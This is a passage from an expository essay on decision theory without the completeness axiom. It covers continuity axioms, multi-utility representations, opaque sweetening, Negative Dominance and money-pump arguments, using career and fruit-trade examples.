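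But we cannot recover those preferences from u. McCarthy and colleagues point out that one-way representations do not in general allow this. The value 0.45 also fits the person's original gap, between 30 and 80 per cent, and it fits someone who ranks lotteries by dominance alone. It also fits an agent with complete preferences who regards M as exactly as good as a 45 per cent gamble. The later theorem is stronger because its condition is "exactly when", so the functions together reproduce the gaps as well as the preferences.

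### Two continuity axioms that force completeness

The theorem assumes a closedness form of continuity, while the usual presentation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes an Archimedean form. The choice between them matters only when completeness is not assumed, and in that case assuming both is a mistake.

In *Continuity and completeness under risk*, Dubra (2011) uses the following versions.

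- Closedness: for any p, q and r, the set of α for which αp + (1−α)q ≽ r contains its limits.
- Archimedean condition: if p ≻ q, then for any r, mixing a small enough chance of r into p gives a lottery that is still strictly better than q.

The Archimedean condition here is slightly stronger than the continuity axiom stated earlier, because r can be any lottery, even one the agent does not rank against p or q. Dubra proves that any two of closedness, the Archimedean condition and completeness imply the third if the agent has at least one strict preference and its preferences are reflexive, transitive and independent in the two-way sense.

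The conflict is easy to find when u(M) is between 0.3 and 0.6. The person prefers a gamble between B and W to M if the chance of B is above 60 per cent, and does not rank the two if the chance is just below 60 per cent. The remaining case is 0.6B + 0.4W, where the chance is exactly 60 per cent.

- If the person strictly prefers it to M, the Archimedean condition fails. Mixing in any chance of W, however small, brings the chance of B below 60 per cent, where the person has no view.
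- If the person does not rank it against M, closedness fails. Gambles with chances of 61 per cent, 60.1 per cent, 60.01 per cent and so on are all better than M, but their limit is not at least as good as M.
- If the person is indifferent, both conditions can hold. But then the gamble at any chance below 60 per cent is worse than M, so the person had no gap to begin with.

The wedge shows why this happens in general. Closedness makes every direction on the edge of the cone K a weak preference. If an edge direction were a strict preference, the Archimedean condition would make all sufficiently close directions strict preferences too, including some outside K, which is impossible because K contains every preferred direction. So every edge direction must be a tie, which means that its opposite is also in K. This is true of a half-plane, which corresponds to a single utility function, but not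 of a wedge narrower than 180 degrees.

In 1971, David Schmeidler had found a more general form of the conflict that does not involve lotteries or independence. Suppose the options form a connected space, one that does not split into separate pieces, and the agent strictly prefers some option to another. If the sets of options at least as good as, or at most as good as, any given option are closed, and the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options are open, then the preferences are complete. Dubra proves the result for lotteries by showing that, given independence, the two conditions on mixtures imply Schmeidler's conditions. McCarthy and Mikkola (2018), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extend Dubra's result to infinitely many dimensions.

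McCarthy and colleagues suggest that, if the examples of incompleteness are convincing, Schmeidler's theorem is a reason to distrust the intuition that very small chances should not make a decisive difference. Both continuity axioms seem to rest on much the same intuition. The theorem could also be read as an argument for completeness, since each axiom looks harmless. McCarthy and colleagues' reading seems right, because the case for completeness would otherwise depend on how a person treats a gamble at exactly 60 per cent, which no one could observe. Hara and colleagues call continuity empirically untestable for a similar reason.

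Closedness is more convenient to keep than the Archimedean condition. An agent that ranks lotteries over W, M and B only by dominance satisfies closedness but violates the Archimedean condition. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) use essentially this example to show that the usual Archimedean axiom is "overly restrictive" for their purposes, and they replace it with a condition on convergent sequences.

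Still, an agent with a narrower gap can keep the Archimedean condition and give up closedness by leaving M unranked against the gambles at the two endpoints and treating other borderline cases the same way.

Closedness can also be doubted for reasons unrelated to borderline gambles. McCarthy and colleagues imagine someone who would take any chance of avoiding torture, however small, over certain torture plus a dollar. Because this preference holds as the chance shrinks to zero, closedness requires certain torture to be at least as good as certain torture plus a dollar, which is absurd.

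McCarthy and colleagues show that an agent with neither kind of continuity still has a representation if its preferences are reflexive, transitive and satisfy two-way independence. Each utility is then an ordered list of numbers, where later entries matter only if all earlier ones are tied. An agent that minimises the chance of W and breaks ties by the chance of B needs one such list. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a set of lists, and it prefers one lottery to another when every list supports the preference. Each entry is still linear in probabilities.

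### Infinitely many outcomes

Step 4 of the proof requires a boundary between K and any point outside it. Closedness guarantees one if there are finitely many outcomes. If there are infinitely many, a sequence of lotteries can converge in several senses, and a cone can contain its limits in one sense but not in the sense the step requires.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok avoided the problem by assuming that the outcomes form a compact space, such as all prizes from $0 to $1 million. They counted lotteries as converging if their expected utilities converge under every continuous utility function. Preferences that are preserved under limits of this kind have a multi-utility representation with continuous functions.

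They left open whether the theorem holds when each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from some larger set. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that it holds if the larger set is countable. If the set is uncountable, some preferences satisfy reflexivity, transitivity, independence and a natural continuity condition, but no set of utility functions represents them. This does not contradict the result for compact spaces, because that result assumes a stronger form of continuity.

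McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, find the same cutoff for the closedness condition that Dubra used. The condition is always necessary for a representation, but it is sufficient only if the number of independent directions in which lotteries can differ is countable. In larger spaces, it is sufficient if the preferences also satisfy countable domination, an axiom that limits how complicated their order can be.

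The multi-utility theorem holds almost unchanged when an agent's possible outcomes can be listed. It can fail for spaces such as all possible amounts of money, but a stronger continuity assumption can restore it there.

### Preferences that are not transitive

If an agent's preferences satisfy independence but not transitivity, we need the earlier representation by groups of utility functions, in which the agent accepts p over q when every group contains a function that supports p over q. With only one group, a single supporting function is enough.

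Applying the one-group rule to the values of u(M) between 0.3 and 0.6 gives a ranking without gaps. M and the 50 per cent gamble are each at least as good as the other, because some values of u(M) favour M and others favour the gamble. The same holds for M and the 55 per cent gamble. Yet the 55 per cent gamble is strictly better than the 50 per cent one, so indifference is not transitive. An observer who recorded every unranked pair as a tie would arrive at exactly these preferences. The same utilities can therefore represent a person with gaps in their preferences or one with intransitive ties.

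Hara and colleagues also study agents with complete preferences that satisfy continuity and independence and contain no strict cycles, such as preferring p to q, q to r and r to p. They show that, for these agents, the groups can be chosen so that they all contain the same function. It follows that, when the set of outcomes is finite, some sure outcome is at least as good as every lottery. Any outcome with the highest utility under the shared function qualifies, because no lottery has a higher expected utility under that function and every group contains it.

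### When beliefs are incomplete too

So far the probabilities have been given, but an agent often has to supply them, as when deciding without a weather forecast whether to hold a party outdoors. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann modelled such choices with "horse lotteries", acts that yield one lottery if it rains and another if it stays dry. Complete preferences that satisfy their axioms determine a single probability for rain and a single vNM utility function.

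If the agent's beliefs are uncertain but its utilities are not, a convex set of probabilities can represent its preferences. Nau notes that the separation argument also applies to the reverse case, with fixed probabilities and a convex set of utilities.

The argument fails if both are incomplete. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two agents with different probabilities and different utilities who agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. They find that the agents' own two probability and utility pairs are the only ones that respect every strict preference the agents share, which rules out any compromise between them.

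To see why, suppose both agents assign W a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. The first assigns rain a probability of 0.2 and M a utility of 0.2, while the second assigns 0.8 to both. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of what it yields in each kind of weather, each multiplied by the probability of that weather.

| | M if it rains | M if dry | B if it rains | B if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
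| First agent | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second agent | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average respects all the shared preferences, and the entries for B imply a probability of 0.5 for rain. But dividing the entries for M by those for B gives M a utility of 0.68 in rain and 0.32 in dry weather. If the value of M should not depend on the weather, the average is not an acceptable compromise. The set of acceptable pairs therefore consists of two separate points and is not convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues had to replace the separation argument with a method that extends an incomplete ranking step by step.

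Nau keeps the separation argument by initially letting utilities depend on the state of the world. When he drops completeness and state-independence from the axioms, he gets a convex set of functions like those in the table. Anscombe and Aumann required that if an agent prefers one lottery to another given some event with positive probability, it should have the same preference given any other event. This makes the value of M independent of the weather when preferences are complete, but Nau shows that when they are incomplete, it guarantees this independence only for at least one function in the set.

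The axiom is weaker here because it can only carry over, from one state to another, preferences the agent has. If the agent doesn't rank M against a 50 per cent gamble given rain, the axiom requires nothing about the same comparison given dry weather. The same difficulty arises in Duarte's *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), where the consequences of acts are quantum measurements. An agent can treat all states alike in the comparisons it makes even when the individual functions that represent its preferences do not.

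Nau needs a stronger state-independence axiom to represent the preferences by probability and utility pairs alone. The resulting set consists of the members of the convex set that give each outcome the same utility in every state. This set is not convex, but it determines all of the agent's preferences, including which acts the agent leaves unranked.

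## Should incomplete preferences satisfy independence?

The representations by sets of utilities in the previous section all assume independence, though their other axioms vary slightly. Most arguments for independence were written with complete preferences in mind. Independence raises a special difficulty for an agent with incomplete preferences, because it can require the agent to prefer one lottery to another when the agent's ranking of the outcomes seems to give it no reason to.

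### Opaque sweetening

Suppose the person does not rank the law career A against the musical career C, or against C+, which is C with a small raise. The person must take one of two closed boxes, each containing a job offer. A fair coin toss decided what went into them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | A+ | C+ |
| Second box | C | A |

Caspar Hare described a case with this structure, now known as opaque sweetening, in *Take the Sugar* (2010). The first box certainly holds a sweetened offer, but the person cannot see which one. If the coin landed heads, the first box holds A+ and the second holds C. If it landed tails, the first holds C+ and the second holds A. The person has no preference between the offers in either case, so they know they would not prefer the first box if they could look inside both. Yet the first box stochastically dominates the second, because it gives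 even chances of A+ and C+, while the second gives even chances of A and C.

This dilemma does not arise in the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting. Suppose there is a third box, with A on heads and C on tails. The first box is better than the third however the coin lands, so the person should prefer it. But a lottery only specifies the probability of each outcome, so the second and third boxes are the same lottery. An agent who ranks lotteries must therefore prefer the first box to the second as well. Independence gives the same result in two steps, by replacing A with A+ and then C with C+. Anyone who wants to leave the first two boxes unranked has to reject treating them as lotteries, and hold that it matters which of their outcomes occur in the same state of the world.

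### Comparing gambles state by state

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson call the rival principle Statewise Maximality. It permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if, in every state, the agent does not prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's.

One argument for this principle appeals to deference. If you know that a fully informed version of yourself would not prefer the first box, then you may share that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot defer to our informed selves in general. For example, one gamble might give A+ on heads and A on tails, and another A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between them, even though your informed self certainly won't be. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet, your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not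 betting, but betting can still be a mistake. So the argument needs a reason to defer to your informed self specifically when it lacks a preference, and nobody seems to have given one.

Another argument starts from the purpose of decision theory, which is presumably to help people get outcomes they prefer. The first box never yields an outcome that the person prefers to what the second box holds. But generalizing this argument into a rule that treats unranked states as neutral, and counts only states with a preferred outcome for or against a gamble, produces cycles. The following gambles over three equally likely states are an example.

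| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | C | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | C |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. In the same way, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in state 2, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in state 3. The rule therefore requires the person to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, even though all three offer the same chances of the same careers.

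Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the considerations behind the ranking. Suppose law pays better and music is more fulfilling. The first box is less fulfilling than the second if the coin lands heads and more fulfilling by the same amount if it lands tails, so fulfilment favours neither box. Pay favours the first box, because it includes a raise whichever way the coin lands. The person therefore has a reason to take the first box and no reason on balance to take the second.

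The state-by-state principle also conflicts with transitivity. Ryan Doody argued in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it never prefers an option that is certain to do no better than the alternative. Francis and Gustafsson show how this can happen. Let T be a terrible job, worse than either career in every respect, and let the three states be equally likely.

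| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | C | T |
| Gamble 2 | T | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | T | A |
| Gamble 4 | C | A | T |

Each gamble differs from the one above it by a single swap between T and a career. The person ranks T below both careers, so these swaps involve no incomparability, and the person should not care which of two equally likely states brings the better job. They are therefore indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4. Now add the raise to both careers in gamble 1. The sweetened gamble gives A+, C+ and T, so it is better than gamble 1 and hence better than gamble 4. But its outcome is not better than gamble 4's in any state, since the comparisons are A+ with C, C+ with A, and T with T. An agent who is permitted to leave the sweetened gamble and gamble 4 unranked, and does so, must either give up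 transitivity or care which state brings the terrible job.

This is a strong case for dominance, but it is not quite neutral, because Francis and Gustafsson rely on Savage's sure-thing principle to ignore the state that a swap leaves alone. That principle is the counterpart of independence for gambles defined on states, so a critic who already rejects independence may not accept it. Taking the first box also does not commit an agent to independence.

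### Negative Dominance

Lederman describes a conflict that remains even when we look only at probabilities. A consumer prefers having more of either apples or oranges, and (4,−2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer has no settled exchange rate between the fruits, so they do not rank (4,−2) or (−2,4) against (0,0), which means keeping what they have. Someone offers them a fair coin toss between (4,−2) and (−2,4). The toss yields (1,1) on average, and they would gladly accept an extra apple and an extra orange. Yet they prefer neither outcome of the toss to keeping what they have.

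Negative Dominance forbids them to prefer the toss. Under this principle, an agent may prefer lottery p to lottery q only if it prefers some possible outcome of p to some possible outcome of q. The person can still prefer the first of Hare's boxes, because it might hold A+ and the second might hold A, and they prefer A+ to A. A stronger principle, Statewise Negative Dominance, would rule out that preference, because it allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if, in at least one state, the agent prefers the first gamble's outcome to the second's.

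Negative Dominance is trivial if the agent ranks all outcomes. For such an agent, if no outcome of p is better than any outcome of q, every outcome of q is at least as good as every outcome of p, and hardly anyone would defend preferring p. The person who ranks B over M and M over W, with a utility for M anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, therefore satisfies both independence and Negative Dominance. The two principles can conflict only when the agent leaves some outcomes unranked.

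Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) supports Negative Dominance with a similar example, about a collector named Mira. She has no preference between keeping what she has, trading two matchsticks for four marbles, and trading two marbles for four matchsticks. Suppose she can instead either keep what she has or toss a coin to decide which of the two trades to make. It would be odd if the choice suddenly became easy. Someone who hates making decisions might welcome the coin, but Mira neither likes nor dislikes coin tosses as such. Lederman asks what could explain a preference for the toss if she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has.

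The example alone does not threaten independence. The argument for the toss assumed that a lottery is as good as its average yield. The consumer can deny this, because the average leaves out how apples and oranges are combined in each outcome. A fair toss between (4,4) and (−2,−2) has the same average yield of (1,1), but one of its outcomes is clearly good and the other is clearly bad. Lederman therefore replaces the assumption about averages with a weaker one.

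### The proof, step by step

The weaker assumption, which we can call the one-fruit rule, applies only to lotteries whose outcomes all contain the same number of apples or all contain the same number of oranges. The consumer is indifferent between such a lottery and its average outcome. For example, a fair toss between winning and losing four apples is as good as no change. Anyone who values each fruit linearly and is neutral about risk satisfies this rule, which doesn't require comparing apples with oranges.

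Lederman's Proposition 2.2 shows that the one-fruit rule, independence and transitivity together violate Negative Dominance for this consumer.

1. The one-fruit rule ties (0,0) with a fair toss between (4,0) and (−4,0), which we can call the apple toss. It also ties (0,0) with the orange toss, between (0,4) and (0,−4).
2. Since (0,0) is tied with the apple toss, independence ties it with an even chance of the apple toss or (0,0). This is the first use of independence. The second use replaces the remaining (0,0) with the orange toss. By transitivity, (0,0) is tied with the lottery L that gives (4,0), (−4,0), (0,4) and (0,−4) with equal chances.
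3. The consumer prefers (−4,4) to (−4,0), since it contains four more oranges. By a third use of independence, replacing (−4,0) with (−4,4) improves L.
4. The consumer prefers (4,−4) to (0,−4). By a fourth use of independence, this replacement improves the lottery again. The result, L′, gives equal chances of (4,0), (−4,4), (0,4) and (4,−4), and is better than (0,0).
5. L′ is also an even mixture of two smaller tosses, one between (0,4) and (−4,4) and the other between (4,0) and (4,−4). The one-fruit rule ties the first with (−2,4) and the second with (4,−2). A fifth and a sixth use of independence put these outcomes in place of the tosses, so L′ is tied with a fair toss between (−2,4) and (4,−2).
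6. By transitivity, the consumer prefers a fair toss between (−2,4) and (4,−2) to (0,0). Since they prefer neither outcome to (0,0), this violates Negative Dominance.

The third and fourth uses of independence replace an outcome with a better one, so dominance alone would justify them. The other four replace one option with another that is tied with it. A defender of Negative Dominance can therefore keep dominance, but must reject at least one of those four substitutions.

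### What the conflict depends on

The proof still works if the consumer would give up one orange only for three or more apples, and one apple only for three or more oranges. The two trades in the proof offer only two for one, so they stay unranked. More generally, the proof needs some amounts a and b such that gaining a apples for b/2 oranges is unranked against no change, and so is gaining b oranges for a/2 apples.

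Neither diminishing interest in each fruit nor dislike of risk removes the conflict. Lederman proves a version in which the apple toss need not be fair. It is enough that the toss is tied with no change at some odds, and that every lottery over one fruit is tied with some amount of that fruit between the lottery's best and worst results. He also allows the exchange rates within one fruit to be imprecise. Suppose an even chance of winning or losing four apples is unranked against anything within one apple of no change, and similar margins apply to other tosses. If the consumer ranks no trades between the fruits, independence still requires them to prefer a fair toss between (−1.5,4) and (4,−1.5) to (−1,−1), although they prefer neither outcome to (−1,−1).

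The conflict disappears if the consumer has no exchange rates under risk. In Proposition 3.3, Lederman includes every utility function that respects the ranking of outcomes in the set, so the consumer ranks lotteries by stochastic dominance alone. One function in the set gives 1 to (0,0) and everything at least as good, and 0 to everything else, so (0,0) scores 1 and the toss between (4,−2) and (−2,4) scores 0. Another gives 0 to (0,0) and everything at most as good, and 1 to everything else, so (0,0) scores 0 and the toss scores 1. The consumer therefore leaves the toss unranked against (0,0), as Negative Dominance requires.

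The transfer test shows why this holds for every pair of lotteries. If p strictly dominates q, at least one of the moves that turn q into p must be a strict improvement, because otherwise the two lotteries would be tied. That move goes from a possible outcome of q to a better possible outcome of p, which is all Negative Dominance requires.

The drawback is that this consumer has almost no preferences about risk. They do not prefer a bet with an even chance of winning a hundred apples or losing one apple over keeping what they have. If they accept such bets on both fruits when the odds are good enough, they have exchange rates under risk that do not follow from dominance. Independence can then imply a preference for a lottery that involves a trade between apples and oranges, even if none of the original bets does.

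### Denying that gaps run in both directions

The proof assumes that the consumer leaves two trades of apples and oranges, (4,−2) and (−2,4), unranked against (0,0). Their midpoint is (1,1), which is better than (0,0), so the outcomes unranked against (0,0) do not form a convex region. If the region were convex, it would have to include (1,1), and the proof's assumption would fail.

As Lederman reports, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti developed a theory for convex regions in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (2008). They represent an agent by a utility function and a "vagueness" function. One of their axioms, the Vagueness Sure Thing principle, is stronger than Negative Dominance. It requires that if p is unranked against q, and s against t, then any mixture of p and s is unranked against the mixture of q and t in the same proportion.

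This axiom seems too strong when the lack of a preference survives sweetening. The person choosing a career ranks neither A+ against C nor C against A. The axiom then implies that an even chance of A+ or C is unranked against an even chance of A or C. But the lotteries differ only in that the first has A+ where the second has A, so the first dominates. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge a conflict of this kind between their axiom and dominance.

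One can drop the axiom and still hold that the unranked outcomes form a convex region. The consumer could then be unable to rank trades that gain apples and lose oranges only if they could rank at least some trades in the opposite direction. Some agents might have one-sided gaps like this in their preferences, but being unable to compare two goods doesn't require the gaps to be one-sided, and such a requirement is especially hard to defend for a consumer who treats apples and oranges alike.

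### Keeping Negative Dominance without independence

Lederman proposes giving up independence. In his theory, a lottery is "good" if the agent ranks every pair of its possible outcomes. The agent is indifferent between a good lottery and its average, and always prefers a dominant lottery. The toss between (4,4) and (−2,−2) is good, so the agent is indifferent between it and (1,1) and prefers it to (0,0). The toss between (4,−2) and (−2,4) is not good, and the theory leaves it unranked against (0,0). Lederman proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance when more of either fruit is better and all trades between fruits are unranked.

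The theory keeps much of what made independence attractive. Independence still holds for any three lotteries if the agent ranks all their possible outcomes against one another. Violations arise only when a mixture combines outcomes that the agent does not rank against one another.

Even so, the violations are hard to justify. In the fifth step of the proof, a coin toss decides between two branches, and the second gives (4,−2). In the first, the consumer can choose either (−2,4) or a toss between (0,4) and (−4,4), and they consider these two options equally good. According to the usual argument for independence, the second branch is irrelevant to this choice because only one branch will occur. Someone who makes the common choices in the Allais problem can answer that a guaranteed million offers a security that a gamble does not. Lederman sees no such explanation here and concludes that these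 violations need a new justification.

Lederman's theory violates independence in two places, although one violation would be enough to block the argument. It does not tie L with (0,0), even though L is an even mixture of two tosses that are each tied with (0,0), and it does not allow the substitution in the fifth step. The first violation seems more awkward, because the consumer regards both tosses in the mixture as exactly as good as what they have. Lederman leaves open whether a theory could avoid this violation while keeping dominance, Negative Dominance and the rule for good lotteries. He also has no formula that represents these preferences in the way a set of utilities represents preferences that satisfy independence, and no single idea from which all his principles follow.

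Negative Dominance faces a second conflict even without independence, as Lederman proves. Suppose every lottery is tied with some outcome, and the number of apples in that outcome depends only on the lottery's chances of yielding various numbers of apples, and likewise for oranges. If a coin toss between a larger and a smaller amount of one fruit is tied with an amount strictly in between, Negative Dominance fails again. Lederman rejects the first two assumptions as poorly motivated. This is reasonable because an agent with incomplete preferences may not find any sure outcome exactly as good as a given lottery, and treating the fruits separately discards the same information that the average did.

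### Giving up Negative Dominance

Someone who represents incomplete preferences by a set of utilities can instead keep independence and accept that Negative Dominance fails. The career example shows this failure if A and C keep their earlier pairs of utilities and a third job, as legal adviser to an orchestra, has utilities of 0.4 and 0.4.

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
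| A | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Orchestra job | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The person does not rank the orchestra job against either A or C, but prefers an even chance of A or C to the job. Both utility functions give this lottery a higher expected utility than the job, because one assigns a very high utility to A and the other to C. This holds even though neither A nor C ranks above the job on both functions.

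Francis and Gustafsson defend this kind of preference with a choice between pay packages. The plain package offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation. The "mystery" package is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. It averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects. If you value money and vacation linearly, you can sensibly prefer the plain package, even if you do not prefer it to either possible outcome of the mystery package. They say Negative Dominance reflects an "overall-ranking fetish" because it ties agents to their overall ranking of outcomes and ignores the considerations that produced the ranking.

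This answers Lederman's question about what could explain Mira's preference for the toss. She likes both marbles and matchsticks, and the toss offers more of each on average. Her reasons hold even though neither prize is better overall, because they don't depend on how the prizes rank overall.

The answer is less convincing if the gaps in an agent's preferences do not come from competing considerations. For example, the agent might never have formed a view about how two outcomes compare. Agreement among the functions would then not explain a preference for the toss in the same way. But the standard examples of incompleteness, such as choosing between careers, do involve competing considerations, and in these cases rejecting Negative Dominance seems more acceptable than rejecting independence.

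A further drawback is that if the consumer's preferences come from a set of utilities and satisfy the one-fruit rule, then every lottery is tied with its average, including lotteries over both fruits (Lederman, Proposition 3.2). To see why, let x and y be the numbers of apples and oranges. A utility function that is linear in each fruit separately has the form k + ax + by + cxy, so an extra apple is worth a + cy. If c is not zero, this value becomes negative once y is far enough above or below zero. The consumer always wants more apples, so c must be zero, and only the averages of x and y matter.

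The consumer is therefore indifferent between the toss over (4,4) and (−2,−2) and the toss over (4,−2) and (−2,4). Lederman found it natural to treat these differently. The result depends on the consumer being able to gain or lose unlimited amounts of fruit. If the amounts are bounded, small values of c are possible, and the utilities can assign the two tosses different values. Independence would still conflict with Negative Dominance, since the proof of Proposition 2.2 uses only amounts between −4 and 4.

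### A dominance argument for completeness

The remaining response is to reject incompleteness. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue for this in ethics, where the question is whether one outcome is better than another. Their argument uses Negative Dominance but not independence. Suppose a choice affects two siblings, and the same coin toss determines their careers under either option.

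| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | one gets A, the other gets C | the careers are reversed |
| Second lottery | both get A+ | both get C |

If law and music are unranked for each sibling, neither outcome of the second lottery seems better than either outcome of the first. When both get A+, for instance, one sibling has a small raise compared with the first lottery, but the other has law instead of music. So under Negative Dominance, we cannot call the second lottery better. Yet the second lottery is better for each sibling, because it gives each an even chance of A+ or C, while the first gives each an even chance of A or C.

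Tarsney and colleagues state this last step as a principle, Personal Good. If everyone has the same chance of existing under both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one, that lottery is better. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle, which favours whatever is better for some and worse for nobody. Given modest background assumptions, Personal Good and Negative Dominance together rule out many kinds of incompleteness. A revised version of the paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* by Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, argues against incompleteness in both moral and prudential value.

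The argument also challenges Lederman's theory, because an agent who cares about both siblings cannot avoid its conclusion by rejecting independence. Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it is based only on each person's prospects and gives no independent weight to how equal the outcomes are. In this example, though, concern for equal outcomes supports the same verdict as Personal Good, because the second lottery always gives the siblings the same career and the first never does.

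This argument for completeness can be no more convincing than Negative Dominance, and the example gives us a reason to doubt that principle. The second lottery gives both siblings better prospects, which is an obvious reason to prefer it, whether or not any of its outcomes is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues themselves think that defenders of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. This is especially natural for those who regard a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings, since the second lottery can rank higher on each of them for a different reason. Defenders of Statewise Negative Dominance cannot give up Negative Dominance, because their principle implies it.

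In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) examine the consequences of keeping independence in population ethics. They combine a set of social utilities with a Pareto principle for lotteries. Given some basic axioms, this yields a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels. For each critical level, a person's existence contributes their welfare minus that level, and one population is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every level in the set.

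Such a theory violates Negative Dominance whenever its critical levels cover a range. Suppose they run from 2 to 8, and a coin toss will either add a person with welfare 7 or prevent the existence of someone with welfare 3. At critical level c, the first change is worth 7 − c and the second c − 3. Each value is positive at some levels and negative at others, so the theory ranks neither change against the status quo. But the average of the two values is 2 at every level, so the theory ranks the toss above the status quo. To satisfy Negative Dominance as well, the theory would have to shrink the range to a single level, and so specify the exact welfare at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse.

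## Whether incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable

Negative Dominance concerns what an agent should prefer. Another argument against gaps is that an agent that acts on them could be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it with something worse than it could have kept. Whether this happens depends on how the agent chooses when it has no preference, which its preferences alone don't determine.

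### Two rules for choosing without a complete ranking

An agent with complete preferences can choose a best option. If some options are unranked, there may be no best one, and the agent needs another rule. The first possible rule lets the agent choose any option to which it prefers no available alternative. Economists call such options maximal. The second, for agents whose preferences come from a set of utility functions, allows only options that are best under at least one function in the set.

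The earlier example shows the difference. Law (A) has utilities (1, 0), music (C) has (0, 1), and the orchestra job has (0.4, 0.4). All three options are maximal, because the person does not prefer any of them to another. But the orchestra job is not best under either function or any weighted average of the two, since every such average gives A or C at least 0.5 and the orchestra job 0.4.

If a fair coin toss between A and C is also available, the orchestra job is no longer maximal, because the person prefers the toss. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, shows that for a certain class of preferences, the two rules allow exactly the same choices when the available lotteries include all mixtures of one another. If some mixtures are missing, the second rule is stricter, because it excludes options that only an unavailable mixture would beat.

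People can usually toss their own coin, which seems to favour the second rule. But anyone who accepts Negative Dominance will deny that the toss is better than the orchestra job, so they have no reason to exclude the job.

Evren's result requires every function in the set to give a strictly preferred lottery higher expected utility, and the sets from the multi-utility theorem often include functions that don't. For the person whose u(M) runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the function with u(M) at 0.6 gives M the same expected utility as a 60 per cent gamble that they strictly prefer, so under the second rule they could choose M over that gamble. Removing the two endpoints from the range prevents this, but if the menu of lotteries has a curved boundary, some maximal lotteries are best only at an endpoint, and the second rule then excludes them.

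Under either rule, the person choosing between two careers can take C over A+, the legal career with a raise, and on another occasion take A over C. A money pump combines these two choices.

### The money pump for completeness

Suppose the person holds A+. A trader offers to exchange it for C and, if the person accepts, then offers to exchange C for A. Neither exchange goes against the person's preferences, but someone who makes both has given up a raise for nothing. (A person who used the same utility function for both choices would escape, because any function in the set that ranks C above A+ also ranks C above A.)

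This is a weak form of exploitation, as Gustafsson acknowledges in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The person can refuse either exchange without acting against a preference. If they stop after the first, the trader has swapped one career for another and may not have profited.

A person who knows both offers in advance can also avoid the trap by keeping A+, because accepting the first offer might leave them with A, which is worse than A+, and cannot leave them with anything better. Gustafsson argues that this caution is rationally required. Making both exchanges is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second is not, because A+ is no longer available and the person does not prefer C to A. So the first is irrational, even if the person would have stopped at C.

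The next step is to exploit this caution. A++ is the legal career with two raises, and C+ is the musical career with one. The person prefers more raises within each career but does not rank any of these legal careers against either musical one. They hold A++ and know they will receive the following offers.

| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | offer 2 |
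| 2 | A | offer 3 |
| 3 | C+ | offer 4 |
| 4 | C | they keep A++ |

To decide what to do, the person works backwards.

1. At offer 4, they might choose either C or A++, since they do not rank them.
2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to C, which is worse than C+, and could not lead to anything better than C+. A cautious person accepts C+.
3. At offer 2, the choice is in effect between A and C+, so they might choose either.
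4. At offer 1, refusing might lead to A, which is worse than A+, and could not lead to anything better than A+. A cautious person accepts A+.

The person gives up a raise at the first offer, although refusing all four offers would have kept A++. Unlike in the two-offer version, a cautious person has no acceptable alternative in this pump. Gustafsson adds that a trader could extend the sequence backwards to extract a much larger payment, provided the gaps remain when the options differ by small amounts of money.

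The argument relies on several premises.

- The person knows all the offers in advance and uses backward induction, which means predicting their later choices and taking them into account. Gustafsson needs this only at points that the person can reach without choosing irrationally.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
- A gap survives some small worsening of either option.
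- If someone with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational. Whether a choice is irrational does not depend on what the person later does.
- Past choices do not matter. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation, however unlikely that situation is.

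The argument needs the third premise because an agent would be no easier to exploit if we replaced every tie in its complete ranking with a gap that any change would close.

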